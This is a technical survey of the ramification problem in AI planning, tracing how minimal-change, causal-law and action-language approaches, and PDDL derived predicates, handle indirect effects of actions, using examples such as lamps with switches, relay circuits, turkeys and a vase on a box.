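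In one of their examples, a robot moves a bookcase with a bird on its top shelf and a television on the bottom one. The bookcase's old location now contradicts the constraint that nothing is in two places, so the program removes the old location. It keeps the facts that the bird and the television are on their shelves and that the shelves are in the bookcase, so the bird and the television end up in the new location too. If the bookcase covers a heating duct or a picture there, the program can derive this from other constraints.

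Sometimes several sets meet the definition. Ginsberg and Smith then kept only the facts that all of them have in common.

### Winslett's criticism

Winslett, in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988), objected that this method makes the smallest change to the *description* of the world, which may not be the smallest change to the world. In her example, a robot called Tyro moves things around Aunt Agatha's living room, which has two ventilation ducts in the floor. Any object on a duct blocks it, and if both ducts are blocked, the room becomes stuffy.

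At first the newspaper is on duct 2, and the television and the bird cage are on the floor. Tyro then puts the television on duct 1. If the list of facts includes "the room is not stuffy", Ginsberg and Smith's method allows two outcomes:

- The newspaper stays on duct 2, and the room becomes stuffy.
- The newspaper flies off duct 2, and the room does not become stuffy.

Winslett thought both outcomes were reasonable, since the description contains nothing about the physics of the ducts. But if Agatha leaves "the room is not stuffy" off the list, the fact still follows from the others, because duct 1 is free. The new list therefore describes the same room, yet the method now allows only the outcome in which the newspaper stays put. Moving the newspaper to keep the room fresh would change one fact on the list without preserving another.

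Winslett proved that adding all the consequences of the description to the list makes things much worse. If the new effect contradicts the old description, the only facts common to all the possible worlds are then the effect, the protected facts and whatever follows from them, so the program would lose the locations of everything else in the room.

The method can also lead to false conclusions. Suppose Agatha asks Tyro to put the television on either duct, then to put it on duct 1, and finally to take it off duct 1. The program adds "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2" to the list after the first request. Neither later request contradicts this, so it stays on the list. After the last request, the program concludes that the television is on duct 2, although Tyro may have put it on the floor.

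Winslett's alternative, the possible models approach, compares complete states instead of lists. For each state that the description allows, it changes only the facts needed to make the direct effects and the constraints true. Like circumscription, it rules out an outcome only if another acceptable outcome makes some but not all of the same changes and no others, regardless of how many changes each makes. With the newspaper on duct 2, this gives the same two outcomes whether or not anyone has written down that the room is not stuffy.

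### Two equally small repairs

Comparing states removes the dependence on wording, but the smallest change can still be the wrong one. Suppose that switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. Someone closes switch 1:

| | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | open | closed | off | satisfied |
| Direct effect only | closed | closed | off | violated |
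| Lamp goes on | closed | closed | on | satisfied |
| Switch 2 opens | closed | open | off | satisfied |

The program can satisfy the constraint by turning the lamp on or by opening switch 2. Either change alters only one further fact, so the program can conclude only that one of the two happened, although in a real circuit the lamp would turn on.

Thielscher attributes the error to confusing evidence with causes. The constraint implies that if switch 1 is closed and the lamp is off, then switch 2 is open. Someone who sees that switch 1 is closed and the lamp is off can therefore infer that switch 2 is open, but this does not mean that closing switch 1 can open switch 2. The constraint specifies only which states are possible, not which facts depend on which others.

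The same thing happens when the robot pushes a box with a vase on it, under the constraint that an object on a box is in the same place as the box. The program can satisfy the constraint by moving the vase with the box, or by leaving the vase behind and dropping the fact that it is on the box.

### Ranking the fluents

Winslett had noticed such unwanted outcomes in the living room example. Suppose the television is on duct 1, the bird cage is on duct 2, and a magazine and the newspaper are on the floor. When Tyro moves the television to the floor, duct 1 should become free and the room should no longer be stuffy. Her method allows this outcome but also five others. In one of them, the newspaper moves onto duct 1, which keeps the duct blocked and the room stuffy. She suggested first minimising changes in where objects are, and then changes in blockage and stuffiness, which leaves only the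 expected outcome.

Lifschitz used a similar idea in 1990. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) describes his example, which also has a lamp and two switches, but the lamp is on exactly when the switches are in the same position. Lifschitz declared the switches to be "in the frame" and the lamp "not in the frame". Inertia applies only to fluents in the frame, so when one switch is flipped, the other stays where it is and the lamp changes. This resembles the division between primitive and derived facts in STRIPS, and again someone has to decide which fluents belong in the frame.

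Thielscher's counterexample is a circuit in which one switch needs to be in both classes. It has three switches, a lamp and a relay, which is a switch-operating magnet. Switch 1 has two positions: "up" connects it to the lamp, and "down" connects it to the relay. When the relay is active, it pulls switch 2 open. The constraints are:

```
up(switch1)   ∧ closed(switch2)  ≡  on(lamp)
down(switch1) ∧ closed(switch3)  ≡  active(relay)
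active(relay)                    →  open(switch2)
```

At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and the lamp and the relay are off. If someone moves switch 1 up, the lamp should go on and switch 2 should stay closed, so switch 2 must be in the class that resists change and the lamp in the class that changes readily. For similar reasons, switch 1 must be in the first class and the relay in the second.

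Now someone closes switch 3 instead. The relay should become active and open switch 2. But there is another way to satisfy the constraints:

| | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Relay | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | down | closed | open | off | off |
| Expected outcome | down | open | closed | active | off |
| Unwanted outcome | up | closed | closed | off | on |

In the unwanted outcome, switch 1 moves up by itself, which cuts off the relay and turns on the lamp. Both outcomes change one switch in the resistant class besides switch 3, so the ranking rules out neither. Moving switch 2 to the other class would fix this but bring back the original problem with the lamp, since switch 2 and the lamp would then rank equally.

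Thielscher concedes that a division into three classes works for this circuit, although no division into two does. Switch 1 is the most resistant to change, switch 2 and the relay come next, and the lamp changes most readily. He objects that this puts similar switches in different classes and that larger circuits may need more classes. Someone must work out how effects can spread through the circuit before choosing the right ranking, but the constraints were supposed to leave that work to the program.

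### Constraints that forbid an action

So far, every violated constraint has required a further change. In *State Constraints Revisited*, Lin and Reiter (1994) pointed out that some constraints should prevent the action instead. In a simplified version of their example, given by McCain and Turner, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. Block 2 is yellow, and someone wants to paint block 1 yellow. If the program treats the decree like the constraint on the lamp, it predicts that painting block 1 will make block 2 lose its colour. The right conclusion is that nobody can paint block 1 yellow while block 2 is yellow.

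Compare this with two switches that a spring connects so that they cannot both be closed, which is another of Thielscher's examples. If switch 2 is closed and someone closes switch 1, switch 2 does spring open. The two constraints have the same form:

```
¬( yellow(block1)  ∧ yellow(block2) )
¬( closed(switch1) ∧ closed(switch2) )
```

In Lin and Reiter's terms, ramification constraints produce indirect effects and qualification constraints produce preconditions. A program cannot determine from the formulas above that the spring is a ramification constraint and the decree is a qualification constraint.

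Ginsberg and Smith had drawn the same distinction earlier, in their work on the qualification problem, which is how to state when an action succeeds without listing everything that could prevent it. McCarthy and Hayes had met this problem in the telephone call, and McCarthy returned to it in 1977 with the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, where countless things could prevent the crossing. In a better-known example of his, a car will not start if there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith separated three difficulties: the program's language may be unable to express some of the obstacles, there may be too many to write down, and there may be too many to check. They addressed only the last two.

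They also proposed deriving obstacles to actions from constraints. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, so a car with a potato in its tailpipe cannot start. But the constraint would also be satisfied if the engine blew the potato out, and a potato in an exhaust nozzle is very unlikely to stop the space shuttle from taking off. Someone therefore has to specify which constraints can block which actions, as Ginsberg and Smith had suggested in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (1987). The program first computes the action's result without those constraints, then treats the action as impossible if the result violates any of them.

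This works well when obstacles depend on indirect effects. Suppose a robot wants to move block A to the place where block B is:

- If the blocks are separate, both end up in the same place, so the move is impossible.
- If a rod joins them, B moves out of the way as A arrives, so the move is possible.
- If a rod joins them and block C is in the place where B would go, the move is impossible again.

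One constraint, that two blocks cannot be in the same place, covers all three cases. Without it, someone would have to write a rule that an object at the destination prevents the move, an exception for objects joined to A, and another rule for when something obstructs those objects. The method does not predict what happens if the robot tries an impossible move. A might stop when it hits B, push it aside or damage it. Ginsberg and Smith acknowledged that predicting this would take a more detailed description, for instance in terms of forces.

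Constraints can reveal only obstacles that follow from something already in the description. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) therefore describes Lin and Reiter's problem as a special case of McCarthy's. A program may derive that the yellow block rules out painting the other one, but it will not derive anything about hawks unless someone has thought to describe them. McCarthy also wanted a program to assume that unlikely obstacles are absent, whereas a planner that derives a precondition from a constraint must still prove that the precondition holds.

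### One constraint in both roles

A single constraint can produce an effect of one action and rule out another action, so sorting constraints into ramification and qualification constraints is not always enough. Thielscher, like McCain and Turner, discusses the constraint that a walking turkey must be alive. If a hunter shoots a walking turkey dead, the constraint correctly implies that it stops walking. The same constraint should make it impossible to entice a dead turkey to walk. Treating it only as a ramification constraint would let the enticement bring the dead turkey back to life, while treating it only as a qualification constraint would make it impossible to shoot a walking turkey dead.

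Ginsberg and Smith's method avoids this, since the constraint can block enticing without blocking shooting. But someone has to decide, for each action and each constraint, whether the constraint can block the action. With 12 actions and five constraints, that is 60 decisions, the same as the number of conditional effects the constraints were meant to replace.

In *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, McIlraith (1997) wrote that she could offer no provably correct way to sort constraints automatically. She gave rules of thumb that constraints describing causes or definitions usually produce effects, and constraints describing physically impossible states usually produce preconditions. She also showed that sorting constraints correctly does not solve the problem of equally small repairs. In a simplified power plant, water enters a tank if the pump is on and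 both the pump and its power supply are working. When someone turns on the pump, Lin and Reiter's policy of minimal change allows three outcomes: water enters the tank, the power supply breaks down, or the pump breaks down.

Researchers still use constraints to derive indirect effects. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) presents a way to update a knowledge graph, a database of facts about things and their relations. The update keeps every stated fact that the action does not delete, and derives the rest from the stated facts and the constraints. It needs no list of indirect effects and no causal rules. If the switch positions are stated facts and the lamp being on is a derived one, closing switch 1 turns on the lamp and leaves switch 2 closed.

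As in STRIPS, someone must choose which facts to state, and an action cannot delete a derived fact directly. The update also detects contradictions but does not repair them. This is the right response when someone paints a second block yellow. But when someone closes one of the two switches joined by a spring, the other switch should open, and the update would only detect a contradiction.

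## Since 1995: causal laws for indirect effects

When two switches are linked by a spring, closing one can force the other open. To predict this, a program needs both the constraint that the switches are never both closed and information about which changes can cause which others. Three proposals for supplying this causal information appeared at the 1995 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal. They came from Fangzhen Lin, who had worked with Reiter on state constraints, from McCain and Turner, and from Thielscher, who published a fuller version in 1997.

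### Why a constraint has no direction

In the lamp example, a program could satisfy the constraint by opening switch 2 instead of turning on the lamp. Rewording the constraint does not prevent this, because these two statements are equivalent in classical logic:

```
closed(switch1) ∧ closed(switch2)  →  on(lamp)
closed(switch1) ∧ ¬on(lamp)        →  ¬closed(switch2)
```

Both rule out only the combination in which both switches are closed and the lamp is off, so a program that accepts the first must accept the second.

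A causal law is a one-way rule. A program may conclude from two closed switches that the lamp is on, but it may not use the law backwards to open a switch. In McCain and Turner's example, being dead causes a turkey not to walk, but walking does not cause it to be alive.

### Lin's suitcase

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, added a predicate called Caused to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, left unspecified, causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. One of Lin's examples is a suitcase that opens when both its latches are up. Slightly simplified, the theory is:

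```
1. holds(up(latch1), s) ∧ holds(up(latch2), s)  →  Caused(open, true, s)
2. ¬holds(up(x), s)     →  Caused(up(x), true, result(flip(x), s))
3. Caused(p, true, s)   →  holds(p, s)
4. Caused(p, false, s)  →  ¬holds(p, s)
5. ¬∃v Caused(p, v, result(a, s))  →  ( holds(p, result(a, s)) ≡ holds(p, s) )
```

Statement 1 is the causal law, and statement 2 gives the direct effect of flipping a latch that is down. A similar statement covers flipping it back. Statements 3 and 4 connect causes with facts. Statement 5 expresses inertia, meaning that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to have a particular value. Lin uses circumscription to assume that the only causes are those the causal laws and effect statements require.

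Suppose latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is closed. Someone flips latch 2, which causes it to be up. Nothing causes latch 1 to change, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to be open. The suitcase could stay closed without violating any constraint if latch 1 dropped, but statement 5 rules this out because nothing causes latch 1 to drop.

If someone then flips latch 1 down, the suitcase stays open, because no law gives a cause for its closing. Modeling a lamp requires further laws for when it goes off.

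Circumscription had failed in the shooting problem because a model could avoid one abnormality by including another. Lin's version prevents this by minimising only the predicate Caused and holding the other predicates fixed. The gun cannot become unloaded during the wait, since no statement gives a cause for that change.

In an online discussion, Peter Grünwald objected that it is unclear what must happen in the world for something to count as "caused" in Lin's sense. Statement 1 applies whenever both latches are up, so a suitcase that has been open for an hour still counts as being caused to be open. This does no harm when predicting the result of flipping a latch. But if someone tries to shut the lid while both latches are up, the theory contains one cause for the suitcase to be open and another for it to be closed. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*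 (Lin 2003) describes a system built on this theory, in which the modeller has to prevent such conflicts by writing a suitable precondition. Lin left deriving these preconditions automatically to future work.

### McCain and Turner's condition on the next state

McCain and Turner wrote causal laws as rules of inference. In their notation, the lamp has three:

```
closed(switch1) ∧ closed(switch2)  ⇒  on(lamp)
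¬closed(switch1)                   ⇒  ¬on(lamp)
¬closed(switch2)                   ⇒  ¬on(lamp)
```

The arrow ⇒ means that a program that has derived the left side may add the right side. Let S be the state before an action, E its direct effects and C the set of causal laws. A state S′ is a possible next state if it satisfies this equation:

```
S′ = { L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E  ⊢C  L }
```

S ∩ S′ contains the facts that are the same before and after the action, and L stands for any single fact or its negation. The equation requires the next state to consist of exactly the persisting facts, the direct effects, and everything that follows from them by logic and the causal laws. Since S′ is on both sides, a program has to choose a candidate state before it can test it.

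In the lamp example, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. Someone closes switch 1. The two outcomes that satisfy the constraint fare differently:

| Proposed next state | Facts that persisted | Direct effect | Added by the laws | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both switches closed, lamp on | switch 2 closed | switch 1 closed | lamp on | passes |
| switch 1 closed, switch 2 open, lamp off | lamp off | switch 1 closed | nothing | fails |

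The second state fails because nothing accounts for switch 2 being open. It was not open before, the action does not open it directly, and its being open does not follow from any law. A third candidate, in which only switch 1 changes, fails because the lamp being off counts as a persisting fact, but it also follows from the laws that the lamp is on.

McCain and Turner proved that, with ordinary constraints in place of the causal laws, this equation allows exactly the same next states as Winslett's possible models approach. Replacing each constraint of the form "if φ then ψ" with the corresponding one-way law can remove some of these states but cannot add any. The improvement on Winslett's method therefore comes entirely from the direction of the laws.

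The same equation can show that an action is impossible. Suppose the only causal law is that being dead causes a turkey not to walk. A walking turkey then stops walking when a hunter shoots it dead. But when someone tries to entice a dead turkey to walk, no proposed state satisfies the equation. If the turkey stays dead, the law contradicts the direct effect, which is that it walks, and if it comes back to life, nothing has caused that change. In McCain and Turner's formulation, an action is impossible if it would imply a change that it does not cause.

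They also gave the two kinds of constraint different forms. For the emperor's decree that at most one of two blocks may be yellow, there are two candidates:

```
True                               ⇒  ¬( yellow(block1) ∧ yellow(block2) )
yellow(block1) ∧ yellow(block2)    ⇒  False
```

Under the first law, painting block 1 yellow makes block 2 lose its colour. The second law can only rule out states, so nobody can paint block 1 yellow while block 2 is yellow. The person writing the laws still has to know which form to use.

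Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg had already used one-way rules in 1993, but combined them with a search for the smallest change. McCain and Turner showed the difference with an action whose direct effect is that either water or wine is on the table. There is no wine in the house, and having no wine causes there to be none on the table. McCain and Turner's equation allows only the outcome with water, while Brewka and Hertzberg's method also allows one in which wine is on the table and the house now has wine.

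### Thielscher's repair, one effect at a time

Thielscher's method starts with the state that the direct effects alone produce and then repairs it in steps. Each step uses a causal relationship of the form "e causes r if condition". The program keeps a record of the effects so far, beginning with the direct ones. It may apply a relationship when e is in the record, the condition holds in the current state and r is not yet true. It then makes r true and adds it to the record, removing the opposite of r if it is there. Any state reached this way that satisfies all the constraints is a possible result.

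The lamp example takes only one step. After someone closes switch 1, the record contains "switch 1 closed". The relationship "switch 1 closed causes lamp on if switch 2 closed" applies, and the resulting state satisfies the constraint.

The circuit with the relay takes two steps. Switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, and the relay and the lamp are off when someone closes switch 3:

| Relationship applied | State afterwards | Record of effects |
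|---|---|---|
| none yet | switch 2 closed, switch 3 closed, relay off | switch 3 closed |
| switch 3 closed causes relay active if switch 1 down | switch 2 closed, switch 3 closed, relay active | switch 3 closed, relay active |
| relay active causes switch 2 open | switch 2 open, switch 3 closed, relay active | switch 3 closed, relay active, switch 2 open |

The unwanted outcome, in which switch 1 moves up by itself, never occurs because no relationship results in switch 1 changing. Nobody has to rank the switches by how readily they change. Switch 2 can be a cause in one relationship and a result in another.

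The two spring-linked switches show why the program needs the record. Their relationships are:

```
closed(switch1)  causes  ¬closed(switch2)
closed(switch2)  causes  ¬closed(switch1)
```

If switch 2 is closed and someone closes switch 1, switch 2 should open. If switch 1 is closed and someone closes switch 2, switch 1 should open. In both cases, the direct effect leaves both switches closed, so the state before the repair cannot by itself determine which switch should open. The record contains "switch 1 closed" in the first case and "switch 2 closed" in the second, so only the relationship that opens the other switch applies.

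The modeller does not have to write the relationships by hand. Thielscher's program derives them from the constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which others. For the lamp, the list has two pairs, (switch 1, lamp) and (switch 2, lamp). The program first rewrites the constraint as a set of clauses:

```
¬closed(switch1) ∨ ¬closed(switch2) ∨ on(lamp)
 closed(switch1) ∨ ¬on(lamp)
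 closed(switch2) ∨ ¬on(lamp)
```

A new effect can violate a clause only by making its last true part false. The program pairs each part that could have become false with each other part that could become true to repair the clause, and keeps the pairings the list permits. The first clause yields "switch 1 closed causes lamp on if switch 2 closed" and the same relationship with the switches exchanged. The program rejects "switch 1 closed causes switch 2 open if lamp off" because (switch 1, switch 2) is not on the list. The other two clauses each yield one relationship for turning the lamp off.

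A switch that belongs to ten such sub-circuits needs 40 relationships instead of 2,048 action laws, and toggling it requires at most ten repair steps. Adding another constraint leaves the existing relationships unchanged. Rewriting a constraint as clauses takes exponential space in the worst case, but Thielscher expected each constraint in a large domain to involve only a few fluents.

### What the modeller must supply

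In all three theories, as with state constraints, someone states a dependency once and it applies to every action. But the theories require different information about each dependency:

| | Lin | McCain and Turner | Thielscher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input for the lamp | causal laws for on and off | three causal laws | one constraint and two influence pairs |
| Preconditions from constraints | written by hand in the 2003 system | depend on the form of each law | follow from the influence pairs |
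| How a program finds the next state | deduction | tests proposed states | repairs the state step by step |

Thielscher's input seems the easiest to provide, because people can decide which states are possible independently of what can affect what. It also distinguishes the spring from the emperor's decree, although the two constraints have the same form. The spring gets an influence pair in each direction, while the decree gets none because painting one block does not affect the colour of the other. When someone tries to paint a second block yellow, no relationship could repair the violation, so the action is impossible.

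Influence pairs can also express a distinction that McCain and Turner's laws cannot. In Thielscher's example, a hunter opens a trapdoor under a turkey, and it dies. The turkey is too alert to walk onto a trapdoor that is already open, so enticing it there should be impossible. Only the trapdoor can therefore influence whether the turkey is alive, and the single relationship is "trapdoor open causes turkey dead if turkey on trapdoor". McCain and Turner's law has to treat the two conditions alike:

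```
on-trapdoor ∧ trapdoor-open  ⇒  ¬alive
```

If the description of enticing includes only the turkey's new location, this law implies that the turkey dies, not that the action is impossible. Lin's theory can distinguish these outcomes because a law can require that something has caused the trapdoor to be open, but only that the turkey is on it.

None of the three theories can supply a dependency that the description omits. If nobody has stated that an object moves with the box it stands on, all three predict that the vase stays behind when the box moves. Thielscher acknowledged that one cannot expect to derive an indirect effect if nothing in the description suggests it.

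### Cycles

Some dependencies run in both directions. Suppose two gears mesh, so that each turns if the other does, and both are at rest while someone whistles. Lin's theory allows the gears to start turning, because each would then cause the other to turn and no statement rules this out. Lin's 2003 paper reduces the problem to the law "p causes p". If p is false before an unrelated action, the theory does not determine whether p stays false. Charles Elkan's 1992 theory, which defined the causes of each fluent by an "if and only if" statement, had the same difficulty.

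McCain and Turner's equation rules out the gears starting to turn spontaneously, because a derivation has to begin with facts that persisted or with direct effects, and neither gear's change from resting to turning can be derived from these. In Thielscher's method, whistling adds nothing to the record that could trigger a causal relationship.

### Effects that occur along the way

Thielscher argued that looking for the smallest change can miss possible outcomes even when all the causal laws are correct. His example adds a light detector to a relay circuit, and the detector stays on once it registers light. Closing switch 1 completes the circuits of both the lamp and the relay. The relay then opens switch 2, which turns the lamp off. The lamp may flash before switch 2 opens, so the detector may end up on or off.

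McCain and Turner's equation allows only the outcome in which the detector stays off. In the final state the lamp is off, as it was at the start, so nothing in the equation accounts for the detector coming on. Thielscher's method finds both outcomes because it also includes the states in between. In one sequence, the lamp comes on, then the detector, then the relay, after which switch 2 opens and the lamp goes off, but the detector stays on. He proved that his method finds every next state that McCain and Turner's equation allows, as long as no law has an "or" in its conclusion.

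However, the intermediate states can include some that never occur. Thielscher later found this problem in his own method and described it in *Reasoning About Actions*. A bowl of soup stands on a table, and the soup spills if one side of the table is in the air and the other is not. Two people lift both sides at once. The direct effects are that neither side is on the ground. The program then infers that each side is in the air, one side at a time. After it updates the left side, the right side is still recorded as not in the air, so the program may infer that the soup has stained the tablecloth.

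Thielscher solved this by distinguishing two kinds of constraint. A steady constraint holds without interruption. For example, each side of the table is always either on the ground or in the air. A stabilizing constraint, such as the rule that a tilted table leads to a stain, can fail for a moment after an action. The program must first apply relationships from steady constraints until all of these constraints hold. It may then apply one relationship from a stabilizing constraint, after which it must restore the steady ones. With this order, both sides are in the air before the program considers the stain, so the tablecloth stays clean. The detector can still register a flash, because all the constraints in that circuit are stabilizing.

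This gives the modeller another decision to make about each constraint. It also treats all nonzero delays alike, so the program cannot determine whether the relay is fast enough to prevent a flash. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Gustafsson 1996) instead represents time explicitly, in a logic where actions have durations. Thielscher objected that people often do not know the exact delays, and that such a description would also have to rule out other actions in the meantime. His rule of thumb was that one step should cover everything that happens before somebody could intervene. A relay opens a switch too quickly for anyone to stop it, so this belongs in the same step. The landing of a knocked-over chair belongs in the next step, because someone might catch the chair as it falls.

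### Uncertain effects and further counterexamples

An effect can be both indirect and uncertain. For example, pushing a box may or may not knock over the vase on it. Lin (1996), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions*, extended the causal approach to actions with uncertain outcomes and argued that whether an outcome is uncertain often depends on how detailed the description is. But Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, found that the main approaches based on causal links between fluents all failed when an action had both indirect and uncertain effects. They proposed a weaker dependence relation that allows a fact to change without forcing it to. Their relation also mentions the action, so it loses part of the advantage of stating each dependency without reference to actions.

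Since Winslett's living room example, theories have handled the known examples until someone found a new one they got wrong. The usual response has been to ask the modeller for more information, such as the direction of a dependency, which of two conditions triggers it, or whether it takes time. It is therefore doubtful that any short form of causal law will cover every case. But many practical domains do not seem to need the finer distinctions. Lin encoded a range of standard planning problems for his 2003 system and reported that in all of them it was straightforward to decide which effects to state directly and which to derive. The most common laws were simple, such as that an object in one place is not in another.

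### Action languages

*Causal Theories of Action and Change*, which McCain and Turner published in 1997, presents a more general formalism that also covers simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and things that change by themselves. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz had already introduced an action language called A in 1993. Action languages describe actions in stylised sentences with a precise logical meaning. The 1997 formalism became the basis of later ones such as C, which Enrico Giunchiglia and Lifschitz introduced in 1998. *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* places the 1997 formalism in a line of work, starting with Lin's, that distinguishes between being true and being caused. C was followed by C+, and later by BC and BC+, the subject of *Action Language BC+*.

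Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, uses a fragment of C+ in which the lamp could look like this:

```
caused  on(lamp)   if   closed(switch1) ∧ closed(switch2)
caused ¬on(lamp)   if  ¬closed(switch1) ∨ ¬closed(switch2)
close(switch1)  causes  closed(switch1)
nonexecutable  close(switch1)  if  closed(switch1)
```

The first two lines are static causal laws, which relate facts in the same state. To test a proposed next state, a program collects the conclusions of all the laws whose conditions are met. The proposed state must be the only one in which these conclusions are all true. Under the law of inertia, a fact that was true before the action and is still true counts as its own cause. If the lamp goes on in the proposed state, the action accounts for switch 1, inertia for switch 2 and a static law for the lamp. If switch 2 opens instead, nothing accounts for that change, so the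 state fails the test.

This definition again allows two gears to start turning with only each other as the cause. If both start turning, each law's condition is met and its conclusion accounts for the other gear, so the definition accepts the state. The 1995 equation avoided this by requiring a derivation that starts from something other than the changes themselves. Anyone who writes static laws in C+ therefore has to watch for such loops.

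People can run these descriptions with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy given rules. *Cplus2ASP*, first published in 2013, describes software that translates C+ into such rules. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses the same technique for a language in which fluents describe a person's emotions. In that language, an action happens only if something triggers it, the description allows it and nothing inhibits it. Researchers have also begun to combine action languages with language models.

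Ji applies causal laws to agent harnesses, the software that gives an AI model its tools, carries out its tool calls and enforces policies. Many harnesses can load or remove tools while the agent is working. An agent that has to multiply 23 by 17 might first load a calculator. Ji represents each component as a module with its own fluents and causal laws, and treats loading and unloading as actions. The laws in force before a module is loaded determine whether loading it is possible and what the direct effects are. The new module's static laws already apply to the resulting state, so loading a module can have indirect effects on existing facts.

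Checking a proposed step takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a goal is reachable is PSPACE-complete, which is no harder than ordinary planning with a fixed set of laws. Ji also compared models of this kind with runs of three existing harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands).

Unloading a module may not restore the state that existed before it was loaded. For example, a policy module might have a static law that disables the email tool whenever a confidential file is open. Loading the module while such a file is open disables the tool. Unloading the module removes the law, but if the tool's status is subject to inertia, the tool stays disabled until something enables it.

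## Since 1998: indirect effects in the planners in use

Most planners still describe actions by add and delete lists, sometimes with conditional effects. With complete lists, a planner can compute the next state quickly, whereas under McCain and Turner's equation a program has to propose a next state and then test it. A planner may generate millions of states before it finds a plan, so a little extra time on each one adds up.

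The lists also help a planner decide where to search. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes ignoring delete lists as a simplification built into the planners HSP, FF and Fast Downward. If actions never delete anything, facts stay true once they become true, and a plan is much easier to find. FF uses the length of this simplified plan as a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Suppose the robot is at a and has to push BOX2 from c to b and then return to a. Without delete lists, ATR(a) stays true throughout, so the simplified plan only has to go to c and push the box. The estimate is therefore two steps, although the real plan takes three.

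### A shared language

The other reason is PDDL, a language that a committee chaired by Drew McDermott wrote for a planning competition in 1998, hoping that researchers would compare their planners on standard problems in a common notation. PDDL includes STRIPS lists and the conditional effects of ADL. Anyone can try a PDDL description on many planners, provided that it uses only features those planners support. According to the Australian National University's undated guide, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS part or a small extension of it.

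The 1998 language also had axioms, which in planning are rules for computing derived predicates. In a passage that Lin quotes, the manual explains that without axioms, every action definition has to describe all the facts the action might affect. But the *PDDL papers* page on the IPC website lists axioms among the features that the 2000 competition left out because nobody had used them. According to *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic* (Grundke and Röger, 2026), version 2.1 of the language dropped axioms because their meaning was unclear. Version 2.2 restored them in 2004, and they are still in the standard. The decision to restore them drew largely on work by Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel. Their paper *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (2005) gave axioms a precise meaning and showed what planners lose without them.

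### The vase as a derived predicate

In PDDL, the vase's position can be a derived predicate. The basic facts, which actions set directly, are that an object stands on the floor at some place (placed) and that one object is on another (on). Variables begin with a question mark:

```
(:derived (at ?x ?p)
    (or (placed ?x ?p)
        (exists (?y) (and (on ?x ?y) (at ?y ?p)))))

(:action push
    :parameters (?k ?m ?n)
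    :precondition (and (robot-at ?m) (placed ?k ?m))
    :effect (and (not (robot-at ?m))  (robot-at ?n)
                 (not (placed ?k ?m)) (placed ?k ?n)))
```

The rule means that x is at p if x stands on the floor at p, or if x is on something that is at p. The push action doesn't mention the vase. After each action, the planner sets all derived facts to false and applies the rule until it yields nothing new. If the vase is on BOX2 with a flower in it, and the robot pushes the box from c to b, the planner computes:

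| Round | New derived fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOX2 is at b | it stands on the floor at b |
| 2 | the vase is at b | it is on BOX2 |
| 3 | the flower is at b | it is on the vase |
| 4 | none | |

No action has to delete the vase's old position, because that position is a derived fact and the planner carries only basic facts over from one state to the next. The flower, which needed a special condition in ADL, moves without any addition to the description because the rule defines "at" recursively.

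Starting with everything false also prevents two meshed gears from setting each other in motion. If each gear turns when a motor drives it or the other gear turns, then without a motor it never becomes true that either gear turns.

Rules that contain "not" can be contradictory. For example, a buzzer that sounds exactly when it is not sounding has no consistent state. To prevent this, Thiébaux and colleagues require that the derived predicates can be sorted into layers. A rule may negate a derived predicate only if that predicate belongs to a lower layer, which the planner has already computed. The official standard is stricter and allows "not" only before basic facts, but Grundke and Röger proved that both versions can define the same derived facts.

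### Facts that actions also set

An action cannot set a derived predicate. This is no problem for the vase, since putting it on the floor changes "on" and "placed", and its position is derived from those. Lin's suitcase is harder, because it stays open when someone pushes a latch back down. If "open" is a derived predicate that is true when both latches are up, it becomes false as soon as one latch goes down, because derived facts depend only on the current basic facts and cannot persist by themselves. An action for closing the lid could not set "open" to false either.

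Thiébaux and colleagues acknowledged that a strict division between basic and derived predicates is somewhat restrictive, and that the causal theories of the 1990s don't make this division. They thought the division was typically sufficient for the problems that interest planning researchers, and it keeps the next state easy to compute.

Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger (2025), in *Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics*, found a way around the restriction for some kinds of constraint. In their example, a block can be on only one other block, so adding "b1 is on b3" automatically removes "b1 is on b2". Their program translates such descriptions into ordinary PDDL by splitting each action into two steps, which doubles the length of plans. The first step records the requested changes. Derived predicates then determine all the changes that follow, and the second step carries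 them out.

The method does not cover constraints that join conditions with "and". To make "A and B" false, the program would have to choose whether to remove A or B. The lamp and its two switches raised the same problem of equally small repairs.

### What grows without derived predicates

Many planners do not support derived predicates, so several researchers proposed translating them into ordinary actions and effects. Thiébaux and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, either the domain description or the shortest plan must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the original, no matter how long the translation program runs.

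The result assumes that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. It also applies only when the rules are recursive. If they are not, a program can translate them in polynomial time without changing the length of the plans. The rule for the vase is recursive, but a rule that a block is clear when nothing is on it is not.

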